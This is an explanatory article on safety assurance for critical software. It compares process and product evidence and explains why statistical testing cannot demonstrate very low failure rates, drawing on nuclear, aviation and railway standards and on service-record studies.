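# Process evidence and product evidence in safety assurance

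## What separates evidence about how a system was built from evidence about what it does?

Safety assurance means giving people good reason to believe that a system will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers do this for aircraft, railway signals, medical devices and nuclear plants, usually before the system enters service and for a regulator who can withhold permission. They offer two broad kinds of evidence. Process evidence is about how people made and checked the system, including their methods, standards, tools, training and audits. Product evidence is about the finished system and includes test results, code analyses, mathematical proofs and operating records. Software safety standards rely heavily on process evidence, and engineers have long disagreed about whether they should.

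The software that shuts down a nuclear reactor reads sensors in the plant, compares the readings with fixed limits and, when a reading crosses its limit, triggers the insertion of the control rods that stop the chain reaction. It rarely has to trigger a shutdown. A regulator deciding whether to license the software might receive the engineers' training records, quality audit reports, code review findings, the share of the code that the tests exercised, the results of those tests, a proof that the code meets its specification and, if the same software already runs elsewhere, its service record there.

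*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), by the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, sets out the evidence that eleven regulators and technical support bodies from nine countries jointly expect. The licensee (usually the company that runs the plant) has to consider evidence about the quality of the development process, the adequacy of the product and the competence of the staff. Operating experience can add support for software that existed before the project began. The regulators hold that nobody can judge software by testing the finished code alone, because the quality of the specification, design and coding greatly affects the result. They also call evidence tied directly to the code "invaluable", since the code is the most accurate description available of what the software will do.

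A case for safety needs claims and arguments as well as documents. The task force defines a claim as a statement that the parties can show, and agree, to be true or false, for example that the software trips the reactor within half a second of a pressure rise. Evidence is the facts or data that support a claim, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. An assurance argument combines these into a reasoned case that a system meets a stated claim, usually one about safety. Nuclear regulators call it a safety demonstration, and other industries often call it a safety case. The task force wants every item of evidence to be logically linked to at least one claim, and it wants unfavourable results included along with favourable ones.

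### Sorting the file

Most of the evidence in the reactor file is easy to sort. Training records and audit reports are process evidence. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) also counts developers' qualifications as process evidence, so there is no need for a third category to match the nuclear regulators' separate heading for staff. Test results and proofs are product evidence, and so is the service record, because it shows how the system behaved.

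In *SLR on Evidence Classification, Structuring and Assessment for Safety* (2012), Nair, de la Vara and colleagues selected 217 studies on safety evidence from 4,963 published between 1990 and 2012. They arranged every type of evidence they found into a tree whose two main branches are process information and product information. The process branch includes plans for development, configuration management and quality assurance, as well as records of the work people did. The product branch includes specifications, hazard analyses, source code and verification results. They also define each type, and the definitions reveal difficulties with the classification.

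Code review can produce both kinds of evidence. In their taxonomy, Nair and colleagues list review results among the results of verification, next to tests and proofs, but define the item as a description of a process or meeting at which people present a piece of work for comment or approval. The minutes of a review are evidence that it took place. If a reviewer finds that the program never checks for a failed sensor, however, that finding is a fact about the program, and would be true even if she had discovered it by accident. The taxonomy partly reflects this distinction by listing review checklists separately, under records of activity.

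The coverage figure is harder to classify. Structural coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that a set of tests has exercised. For the most critical aircraft software, developers must achieve a demanding form called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose that the reactor software must trip when pressure is above 155 bar and temperature is also above its limit. Three tests are enough for MC/DC: both values high, only pressure high, and only temperature high. If the programmer typed 165 instead of 155, and the testers used 170 bar as the high pressure and 140 as the low one, all three tests would pass with full coverage of the decision. Yet the program would not trip at 160 bar, even with the temperature above its limit. The coverage figure therefore describes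 the testing and does not show whether the program behaves correctly, although Nair and colleagues reasonably group coverage results with other test results.

Still, coverage provides some evidence about the product. Rushby points out that aircraft developers have to derive their tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code. If tests that exercise every requirement leave part of the code untouched, either the requirements lack detail or the code contains something that no requirement specifies. Full coverage obtained this way is therefore evidence that the program has no unreachable code, which is a property of the program.

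Both cases suggest sorting evidence by the claim it supports, not by the type of document. The same review report is process evidence for the claim that the team followed its plan and product evidence for the claim that the program handles a failed sensor.

Some evidence is about other evidence. In *Software safety*, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010) consider a claim about a missile's software that rests on black-box tests, which check inputs and outputs without reference to the code. A sceptic can ask whether the testers were independent of the designers, whether they generated their cases systematically, and whether they ran them on the final code and the real hardware. The answers are facts about process, but they are used to justify trust in a product test. Evidence that another piece of evidence deserves trust is called backing evidence. A tester's training record and a designer's may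 look identical, but a regulator reads the tester's as backing for the test results and the designer's as a direct, if weak, reason to expect a good design.

### Random and systematic failure

Software standards give process evidence so much weight because of how software fails. A relay in the shutdown system fails because its contacts corrode or its spring wears out. These failures are random, so nobody can predict when a particular relay will fail, but an engineer can use records from thousands of relays to estimate how often it happens. Software does not corrode or wear out, and Habli and colleagues class its failures as systematic, caused mainly by faults in specification and design. The task force defines a systematic failure as one that follows deterministically from some cause and can be remedied only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures, the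 documentation or similar factors. Running a second copy of the same program does not protect against such a failure in the way a second relay protects against wear in the first, because both copies fail on exactly the same inputs.

It may then seem odd to speak of the probability that a program fails. The chance comes from the inputs. For a system that waits and acts only when needed, engineers use the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails when called on to act. Write *p*(*x*) for the probability that a demand takes the form *x*, and *F* for the set of demands that the program mishandles. Then

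pfd = Σ *p*(*x*), summed over every *x* in *F*.

Suppose the reactor software has a fault that makes it fail whenever two sensors cross their limits in the same scan. If one demand in 2,000 has that pattern, the pfd is 5 × 10⁻⁴. In a plant where one demand in 50 has it, the same code has a pfd of 2 × 10⁻². The pfd therefore depends on the operational profile, which is the range and frequency of the conditions the system meets in use. Engineers who knew *F* would repair the program, so in practice they have to estimate the sum without knowing its terms.

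### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), is the general standard for safety functions that depend on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment. Several industries have derived their own standards from it. A developer first works out how much a safety function has to reduce the risk, then uses this to assign the function one of four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level covers a band of target failure rates. The bands below come from the pre-publication text of the first edition (IEC, 1997).

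| SIL | Low demand mode: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous mode: probability of dangerous failure per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ≥ 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | ≥ 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | ≥ 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | ≥ 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | ≥ 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | ≥ 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | ≥ 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | ≥ 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ |

(The version in Habli and colleagues has the inequality signs of the on-demand column the wrong way round, so that no number satisfies any of its rows.)

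A reactor trip belongs in the low demand column because the plant rarely calls on it, while a controller that must work correctly from minute to minute belongs in the other column. The imaginary fault above would put the trip software in the SIL 3 band at the first plant and in the SIL 1 band at the second. No developer may claim better than the lower edge of SIL 4 for a single system, whatever the quality of the work. IEC judged 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour to be the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time, and kept both figures in the 2010 second edition.

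Each level comes with a set of measures for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, which developers must apply more rigorously as the level rises. These measures are hard to connect to the target failure rates. A note in the 1997 text says that reliability prediction can establish whether a system meets its target only for hardware, and that assessors have to rely on qualitative techniques and judgement for systematic failures. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the first part of the second edition, repeats in its introduction that in general nobody can quantify the probability of systematic failures. The same sentence allows a developer who has met all the requirements to claim that the function achieves its target failure rate. IEC says the requirements themselves come from experience and judgement in industry.

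The standard does allow for some product evidence. Under the 1997 text, a developer could rely on a single system at SIL 4, the highest level, only if analysis and testing had explicitly shown that it met its target, or if its components had extensive operating experience in a similar environment and there was enough hardware failure data.

### Software levels in aviation

Aircraft certification also starts from failure rates. Rushby explains that American and European rules sort failure conditions by severity and require more severe conditions to be less probable. A catastrophic condition, one that would prevent continued safe flight and landing, must be "extremely improbable", which usually means 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Rushby justifies this figure by considering a fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10⁷ hours in total. If each aircraft has ten systems,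 each with ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and each condition occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, about one such event would be expected in the fleet's lifetime. The figures for the next two grades of severity are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵.

The analysis stops using failure rates when it reaches software. The guideline for airborne software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B in 2012. Developers assign each piece of software a level from A to E according to how bad the consequences of its failure could be, and the level determines how many objectives they have to meet. Typical objectives are to write certain plans, trace each requirement through to code and tests, and review the design. The counts of objectives for DO-178B come from Rushby, and those for DO-178C come from Rapita Systems, a supplier of verification tools.

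| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178B | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 66 | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 65 | 69 |
| C | Major | 57 | 62 |
| D | Minor | 28 | 26 |

DO-178C has no objectives for level E, which covers software with no effect on safety. The largest increase is from level D to level C, where the number of objectives more than doubles. Level A has only one or two more than level B, but its objectives include MC/DC testing, and people independent of the development team must do more of the work. According to Rapita Systems' *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, 43 of the 71 objectives at level A concern verification. The paper describes objectives in general as process requirements, but much of what developers produce to meet them, especially test results, is evidence about the product.

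DO-178B, as quoted by Habli and colleagues, states that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software", and that safety analysts cannot use the levels in their calculations as they use hardware failure rates. Level A is easy to misread as meaning that software fails less than once in 10⁹ hours, and Rapita Systems prints that figure beside the level in its table.

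The IEC standard lets developers claim the target failure rate after following its measures, and the aviation guideline does not, but both have the same difficulty. The target is a rate, while the requirements for meeting it concern the developers' conduct and the correctness of the code. Rushby calls this a conundrum, because developers supply more evidence of correctness at the higher levels, and it is not obvious why that should mean a lower rate of failure. Correctness has no degrees that correspond to 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹. A program either meets its requirements or has a fault, and a faulty program may fail often or almost never, depending on the demands placed on it.

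Habli and colleagues attribute the problem to a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. A failure rate expresses chance in the world, namely how often the system will fail. Diligent development and checking instead reduce uncertainty in the assessor's knowledge of the system. An argument that infers a failure rate from diligence therefore has to connect the two, and neither standard explains how. If software built to higher levels failed less often in service, that would be some justification for making the inference anyway. Measuring the failure rate directly by testing would avoid the inference, but at the rates in these tables the tests would take impractically long.

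## Why can testing alone not show that critical software is safe enough?

In principle, testers could measure the failure rate of the reactor's shutdown software without knowing anything about its developers. They would use statistical testing, which means drawing demands at random from the operational profile, running the software on each one and counting the failures. In ordinary testing, testers pick awkward cases to try to find faults. The best possible result of a statistical test is a long run with no failures, and a short calculation shows how much this can prove.

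### The length of a failure-free test

Suppose that the pfd is *p*. The software then handles a single demand correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent demands with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the pfd is higher than *p*, a run of *n* successes is even less likely. Any program with a pfd above *p* will therefore fail at least once during the test with a probability of more than 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians take this number as the level of confidence that a failure-free test gives in the claim that the pfd is at most *p*. For 95% confidence, (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, so

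*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

For software that runs continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of demands. At a constant failure rate λ, the chance of no failure in *t* hours is exp(−λ*t*), so 95% confidence requires about 3/λ failure-free hours. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) tabulates the requirements for targets down to 10⁻⁸ per hour, and the last row below uses the same formula. The times in years are for a single unit.

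| Claim | Failure-free testing for 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per demand | 3,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 10⁻⁴ per demand | 30,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours (34 years) | 460,000 hours (52 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) | 4.6 billion hours (about 525,000 years) |

The confidence level depends only on the test. Strigini and Fenton (1996) point out in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety* that two programs that pass the same number of tests receive the same bound, even if leading professionals wrote one and unskilled amateurs wrote the other. To use what they know about the programmers, assessors need a different calculation that starts from prior beliefs.

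### Where 10⁻⁹ comes from

The last row of the table matters for the most critical aircraft systems. Rushby derives its figure from a fleet calculation that assumes about 10⁷ flight hours in all, and adds that European guidance reaches the same figure from accident records. Aircraft of the generation before software became widespread had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these. Keeping to that record allows a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all the systems together, or 10⁻⁹ for each of 100 potentially catastrophic conditions.

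The figure is a reasonable target. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about one chance in ten of suffering at least one such failure in 30 years. However, the figure is impractical to measure before the aircraft enters service, because the test would have to last 300 times the total flying time of Rushby's fleet. If every aircraft in that fleet retired without a failure, the record would support a claim of only about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 95% confidence.

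### The chance of continuing to work

Passengers care less about confidence bounds than about whether the software will keep working. Littlewood and Strigini calculate this for an observer who knows almost nothing about the software beforehand and treats every possible failure rate λ as equally plausible. After the software has run for *s* hours without failing, high rates become implausible, and the observer's belief about λ follows the density *s* exp(−λ*s*). Averaging the chance of surviving another *t* hours, exp(−λ*t*), over that density gives

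P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *s* / (*s* + *t*).

When *t* equals *s*, the probability is one half, so software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. By the same formula, it has a 99% chance of completing a ten-hour flight, but only a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 10⁹ hours.

Littlewood and Strigini concede that this state of ignorance is unrealistic, so they also consider an observer who starts with some faith in the software. In their example, the observer concludes after 1,000 hours of testing that the software has an even chance of running for a million hours. To reach that conclusion, the observer must have given it a 46% chance before the test began, so the testing added only four percentage points.

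### Attempts to shorten the wait

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, ask how long testers would wait to see a failure. Their example is a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or about 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is ten times stricter than the aviation figure. The first failure would take an average of 10¹⁰ hours (1,141,550 years) to appear with one copy on test, and 10⁹ hours (114,155 years) with ten copies running at once. They think cost will rarely allow testing more than ten copies of a fault-tolerant system.

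One failure is also too little data for a sound decision. Suppose the testers tolerate a 5% risk of rejecting a system that meets the requirement and a 1% risk of accepting one that is ten times worse. They would have to wait for three failures, which would take an average of 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Reliability growth models fit a trend to the successive failures as developers find and repair faults, then extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli apply one to a program from an earlier experiment, which failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on fewer than one in 1,000 after six. If the trend continued, the program would meet their requirement after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Later faults take so long to find because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. Littlewood and Strigini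 cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the versions vote on each output. If each version fails on one execution in a million, and they fail independently, then two or more will fail together only about three times in 10¹² executions. Butler and Finelli accept this reasoning for electrically isolated hardware but not for programs, because people writing to the same specification can make related mistakes. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. For more reliable programs, testing cannot show whether the versions fail independently. If two versions failed together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per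 hour, a century of testing would most likely show no such event, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions were independent.

### When the assumptions fail

The calculation of test length is valid only if its assumptions hold, and the operational profile is the easiest to get wrong. The reactor software discussed earlier fails whenever two sensors cross their limits together. At the plant where this happens on one demand in 2,000, a test of 3,000 demands will miss the fault about 22% of the time. The resulting claim of a 10⁻³ pfd would still be true there, but the pfd would be 20 times worse than claimed at the plant where the sensors cross together on one demand in 50.

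Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the inputs in future use must have the same distribution as those in the test, because a single unusual input can matter. Some critical software stops performing its normal function when a particular combination of inputs switches it into a maintenance mode. If that combination never occurs in the test but occasionally occurs in service, the software will fail in a way that the test did not reveal. The testers may not even know what all the inputs are. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

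The demands also have to be independent. Ladkin and Littlewood report that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up so that the leftover contents can seed its random-number generator. Each run may therefore depend on the one before. Daniels and Tudor argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to model software execution as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with the same chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that their examples did not meet the model's conditions. Ladkin's reply defends the mathematics, but assessors still have to show that a real system meets those conditions, which Ladkin and Littlewood admit might not be easy.

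Testers also need a dependable way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, called a test oracle. If the oracle detects only a random half of failures, then 3,000 demands with no detected failures support a claim of 2 × 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻³. If it always misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. This matters in aviation because Rushby concludes from incident reports and anecdotal evidence that essentially all failures of flight software come from faulty requirements and none from programming errors. An oracle based on the same faulty requirements will accept the wrong outputs they produce. A more independent check takes time, and Butler and Finelli observe that testing an input often takes much longer than running the software on it.

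Finally, the software must stay the same. Suppose it fails on demand 2,900 of a planned 3,000. The developers will repair it, but the repair may introduce a new fault. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, stresses that there is no limit to how much harm a bad repair can do. He says the conservative course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only its failure-free running since the repair, so the testers would start again from zero. Littlewood considers the risk of a bad repair the most serious objection to using reliability growth models for safety-critical software, whatever the reliability target, because they extrapolate from earlier versions and assume that the last repair was sound.

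### What testing can achieve

Within these limits, statistical testing works well for some systems. Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has a software-based protection system backed up by a simpler hard-wired one. The original requirement for the software was a pfd of 10⁻⁴. Engineers tested it intensively before licensing, but Littlewood explains that the tests were not statistically representative of operational demands and so could not directly support a claim about reliability. Experts considered the tests alongside an analysis of the code and evidence about the development process, and agreed that the evidence justified 10⁻³ but not 10⁻⁴. A re-examination of the plant's wider safety case found that 10⁻³ was enough. After licensing, engineers ran a separate statistical test on the scale needed to support 10⁻⁴ with 99% confidence, which is about 46,000 demands without a failure.

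In practice, testing can demonstrate a pfd of about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. Rushby says that testing in the nuclear industry typically aims for 10⁻³, and Littlewood and Strigini cite draft British guidance from 1991 under which nobody could assume a pfd better than 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software. This range corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 3, and SIL 4 begins at 10⁻⁴. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating SIL 4 software, while recognising that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

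Reactor protection is a favourable case for testing because real demands are rare and testers can simulate them much faster than they occur. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, even their very strict requirement would need only about 1.3 years of testing. They consider this optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testers can do little to speed up the test. For continuous systems, testing even the weakest claim in the SIL 1 band, 10⁻⁵ per hour, would take 34 years on one unit, or about four months on 100 units.

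In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that developers should still measure reliability where they can. He shows that this is possible in at least one meaningful case, but thinks it unlikely to be practical in every case, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who do only what a standard requires may then miss opportunities to reduce risk.

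### What took the place of testing

For the most demanding claims, most of the support has to come from something other than test statistics. The committee behind DO-178B considered setting numerical requirements for the probability of errors remaining in software after verification. It decided that the available methods could not provide enough confidence and relied on the standard's objectives instead. Strigini and Fenton describe a similar response across most of the software industry, where assessors appraise the development process qualitatively and, if they need a probability, derive it by "engineering judgement".

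The American aviation target of 10⁻⁹ excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that if the figure came from an analysis of risk to the aircraft, it should cover every cause of failure, including design faults. They read the aviation guideline as calling for a very low probability of failure, then accepting an insufficient method of certification because nobody can demonstrate that probability. Littlewood agrees that good development practice is necessary for extremely reliable software, but says there is no evidence that it is sufficient.

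## Does software built to a stricter standard fail less often?

If the safety standards worked as intended, equipment built to SIL 4 would fail dangerously about a tenth as often as equipment built to SIL 3, and level A aircraft software would fail less often than level B. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?*, asked how much evidence could be found that risk varies with level, and questioned some of the standards' assumptions. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, reported that there was still no public evidence of the defect rate that level A software achieves, or of any difference between the five levels.

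The low target rates that make testing impractical also make it difficult to compare levels directly. If some level B software failed dangerously once in 10⁷ hours, the aviation figure for hazardous conditions, researchers would need about 3 × 10⁷ hours of operation for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Level A software with a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would probably show none in that time, but one failure against none is weak evidence of a difference. Researchers have therefore tended to count faults in the code, or to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate for one level at a time.

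In 1996, Shooman searched Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) databases for software failure rates. *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?* (Short, 2019) reports that he found evidence suggesting rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. This is consistent with the aviation target of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but also with software that misses the target by a factor of 50. Because the figure covers only critical software, it also cannot show whether less critical software fails more often.

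### The C-130J analysis

In the mid-1990s Lockheed was developing software for the C-130J Hercules, a military transport aircraft, under DO-178B. The UK Ministry of Defence, the launch customer, also required static analysis, in which analysts examine code without running it to establish properties that hold under any operating conditions. Lloyd's Register and Aerosystems each did about half of the analysis, which covered only level A and level B software because analysing all the aircraft's software would have cost too much.

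German, who led a group at the defence company QinetiQ that advised the ministry on certification, published the results in *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (2003). He reported no significant difference between level A and level B code in the rate of anomalies, meaning anything the analysts recorded as wrong. He used this finding to answer developers who thought testing made static analysis unnecessary. Level A requires MC/DC testing and level B does not, so if the extra testing removed the faults that static analysis finds, level A code should have had fewer of them.

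The programming language made a much larger difference. The table shows German's figures for four of the six languages, in anomalies per thousand lines of code. SPARK is a restricted form of Ada that lets tools check properties of a program mathematically.

| Language | Worst program | Average | Best program |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 500 | 26 to 167 | 12.5 (automatically generated code) |
| Pascal | 167 | 50 | 50 |
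| Ada | 50 | 25 | 4.8 (automatically generated code) |
| SPARK | – | 4 | – |

About 1% of all the anomalies had safety implications. If that share held for Ada, the average Ada program had one such anomaly in every 4,000 lines.

German does not give separate rates for levels A and B, or say how many programs he compared at each level. DO-178B also has only one more objective for level A than for level B, so even a sound finding of no difference between them would not show whether level A software is better than level D software.

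In its brochure *SPARK*, Praxis Critical Systems says that Aerosystems did its analysis after the aircraft had been certified, and found significant safety-critical errors in code that had already passed at level A. Praxis agrees with German that levels A and B did not differ. Praxis sold SPARK, and its comparison of languages is more favourable to SPARK than German's. It gives SPARK a tenth of the error rate of Ada, and Ada a tenth of the rate of C. In German's table, average Ada has about six times as many anomalies as SPARK, and average C has between one and seven times as many as Ada.

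Daniels, who led one of the analysis teams at Lloyd's Register, disputes the timing. In *OpenSSL Bug* (2014), a post to a mailing list on system safety, he explains that schedule pressure forced Lockheed's suppliers to deliver many programs for analysis before formal verification. He analysed the C program with 500 anomalies per thousand lines himself. Its developers were supposed to be working to level B, but the design did not satisfy the requirements and the code did not satisfy the design. In *Thorough Test Suite?* (2019), another discussion on the list, he adds that the supplier had never developed safety-critical software and had used a single contractor to write the code. The engineer responsible for approving the software rejected it, and another vendor supplied a replacement.

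The analysts also recorded seven categories of anomaly, from defects that could cause a catastrophe to spelling mistakes in documents. Daniels concludes that the figures do not support German's claims about DO-178B. Martyn Thomas, who took part in the 2019 discussion, said that German's article had misled him.

The accounts may describe different parts of the software. When a former member of the Praxis team asked whether all the code had been untested, Daniels replied that some of it might have gone through full verification first, but most had not. Neither he nor Praxis says which programs had been fully verified.

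If Daniels is right about most of the code, we can learn almost nothing from German's comparison of levels. Much of the difference between level A and level B is in the testing, so we would expect code that nobody had yet tested to look much the same at both levels. German also found surprising amounts of dead code at both levels, which fits this explanation because coverage measurements should reveal dead code.

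If Praxis is right about even one program, software certified at level A can still contain safety-critical errors. But that would not show how often the errors cause failures, or whether software certified at lower levels contains more of them.

The comparison of languages is more convincing, and Daniels accepts that SPARK did better than average Ada, which did better than average C. However, only one program was in SPARK, and he recalls that anomaly rates differed more between vendors than between languages. The best C programs had fewer anomalies than the worst Ada programs. SPARK's result may therefore be partly due to the people who used it.

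### Why a count of faults is not a failure rate

*Experience with static analysis* (Stroud, 2026) shows how much these counts depend on what analysts include. It describes work by the British consultancy Adelard on systems that already have safety certificates, with a case study of the software in the input and output modules of a widely used industrial control system. The analysis tool reported 2,462 findings in 165,785 lines, or about 15 per thousand lines, which would place the program between average Ada and SPARK in German's table. Analysts judged 95 of these findings significant, grouped them into 13 issues and kept 8 after further review. The final figure was 0.07 per thousand lines, about 200 times lower than the first and below the 0.1 that McDermid and Kelly, whom Stroud quotes, regard as exceptional.

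Even a careful count of faults does not measure how often each one will cause an error. One of Stroud's examples is a timer that copies a 32-bit clock reading in two 16-bit halves. If the lower half of the clock rolls over between the two copies, the program records a start time about 65 seconds too late. This can happen only during a 100-nanosecond window that recurs every 65.5 seconds. A program that reads the clock once a second will therefore make the error about once every 20.8 years, and in a plant with 60 such devices it will occur about every four months.

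This is a rate of about 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for each device. If the error were dangerous, this fault alone would keep the device out of the SIL 2 band. Testers would be unlikely to find it, yet a count of faults would give it the same weight as one that causes a failure every day or one that never does. To get a failure rate from the eight faults, somebody would have to do a similar calculation for each one, and for any the analysis had missed.

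### Railway signalling

An estimate from service records avoids this problem because it can be made without knowing the faults. Railways now have enough SIL 4 equipment in service for such an estimate, and Short, a retired signalling engineer, attempted one with public data. The SIL 4 band runs from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour.

Short started with the on-board units that supervise trains under the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), and with four types of interlocking, which prevents signallers from setting conflicting routes. He took most of the numbers from manufacturers' data sheets and assumed that installations had grown steadily.

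| Equipment | Number in service | Estimated hours |
|---|---|---|
| ERTMS on-board units | 12,950 vehicles by 2018 | 3.0 × 10⁸ |
| SSI interlockings | about 750 by 2007 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| Westrace interlockings | over 1,200 by 2014 | 1.5 × 10⁸ |
| LockTrac L90 interlockings | about 400 by 2014 | 0.6 × 10⁸ |
| Elektra interlockings | 310 by 2016 | 0.5 × 10⁸ |
| Total | | 7.1 × 10⁸ |

Some of these numbers are rough. Short derived the 400 LockTrac units from a total of 20,000 signals by assuming 50 signals per interlocking. For the ERTMS units, he counted only a third of the possible hours, because trains do not run all day and the source counted vehicles under contract.

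Short assumed that a railway accident caused by this equipment would have attracted publicity, and he knew of none. Zero accidents would give a rate of zero, so he divided one assumed accident by the hours and obtained 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour as a reasonable upper limit. By the formula for failure-free testing, confidence in that limit is only about 63%. For 95% confidence, the limit would be about 4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.

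The SIL 4 target concerns unsafe failures, however, and most of these do not cause accidents. For example, a signal may wrongly show green when no other train is nearby. Since companies rarely publish such failures, Short borrowed a ratio from cases in which drivers passed red signals. In Britain between 1992 and 2001, just over 200 of these cases a year could have caused an accident, and there were four accidents over the whole period, or about one per 500 cases. Short widened this to between 100 and 1,000 unsafe failures per accident. Multiplying by an accident rate rounded to 10⁻⁹ gave him between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ unsafe failures per hour.

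This is in the SIL 2 band, although the equipment was built to SIL 4. The result is an upper limit set by the amount of data, so the equipment may perform better than SIL 2. Ten times as many accident-free hours would have lowered the limit by a factor of ten. The borrowed ratio adds uncertainty. Short argues that a red signal passed in error and a false green both put a train where it should not be, so similar safeguards prevent a collision. But a driver who passes a red signal may realise the mistake and brake, which a driver shown a false green has no reason to do. If false greens are more likely to cause accidents, fewer of them would occur per accident, and the true rate of unsafe failures would be lower than Short's figure.

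Short then considered equipment for which he had no numbers. He doubled the interlocking hours and assumed that each interlocking had 25 remote trackside units and 25 axle counter evaluators, which detect trains by counting wheels. With 500 unsafe failures per accident, the rate came to about 10⁻⁸ per hour, at the edge of the SIL 4 band. He calls this a conjecture that needs more data. About 97% of the hours come from the assumed trackside units and axle counters.

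Even a firm figure of 10⁻⁸ would not show that the stricter measures were responsible. Short did not estimate a rate for equipment at lower levels, and some of the interlockings are older than the railway standards. He includes them because their designers were already following the good practice later recorded in the standards. This is reasonable, but it means the estimate partly reflects how experienced signalling companies work with or without a standard. Short also points out that the European standard for railway software has the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4. Developers therefore do the same software work for two targets that differ by a factor of ten, so there is no reason to expect the measures themselves to produce a difference between those levels.

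### Industrial controllers

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation, reviewed a larger body of operating experience. It covered controller platforms whose software was built to SIL 3 and which had run for more than 1.6 billion hours in total. A platform is the hardware and basic software to which engineers add a program for a particular job, such as shutting down a reactor. EPRI found no evidence of a software common-cause failure, in which the same fault disables several units at about the same time. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the US nuclear industry's trade association, relied on EPRI's work in a draft proposal to regulators, *Guidance for Addressing Software Common Cause Failure* (2021).

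If the records were complete and the conditions relevant, 1.6 billion hours without a common-cause failure would support an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ such failures per hour at 95% confidence, one-fifth of the bottom of the SIL 3 band. But the SIL 3 target covers every dangerous failure, including the failure of a single controller, which a count of common-cause failures would leave out. The absence of common-cause failures therefore cannot by itself establish that certified equipment achieves its SIL targets, although the Nuclear Energy Institute describes the research as conclusive evidence that it does.

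*NEI Responses to NRC Staff Comments on NEI 20-07, Draft B* (2021) shows that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also asked why EPRI's method would have identified common-cause failures and how anyone had determined that none occurred. NEI replied that it had revised its justification for relying on SIL 3 certification. It also agreed to make clear that the research concerned platforms in isolation, not specific systems. The distinction matters for a reactor because many faults could lie in the program that engineers add to the platform.

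A consultancy, Nuclear Automation Engineering, offered another explanation for the clean record. Many industries that use these controllers have fewer redundant units than a nuclear plant and use them for varied jobs, so a fault that several controllers share may be triggered in one plant and not in another. In a nuclear plant, redundant controllers do the same job, so the same event can trigger a shared fault in several of them at once. The consultancy added that a fault that stops a controller from acting can stay hidden until the plant needs the controller, so hours spent waiting would not reveal it.

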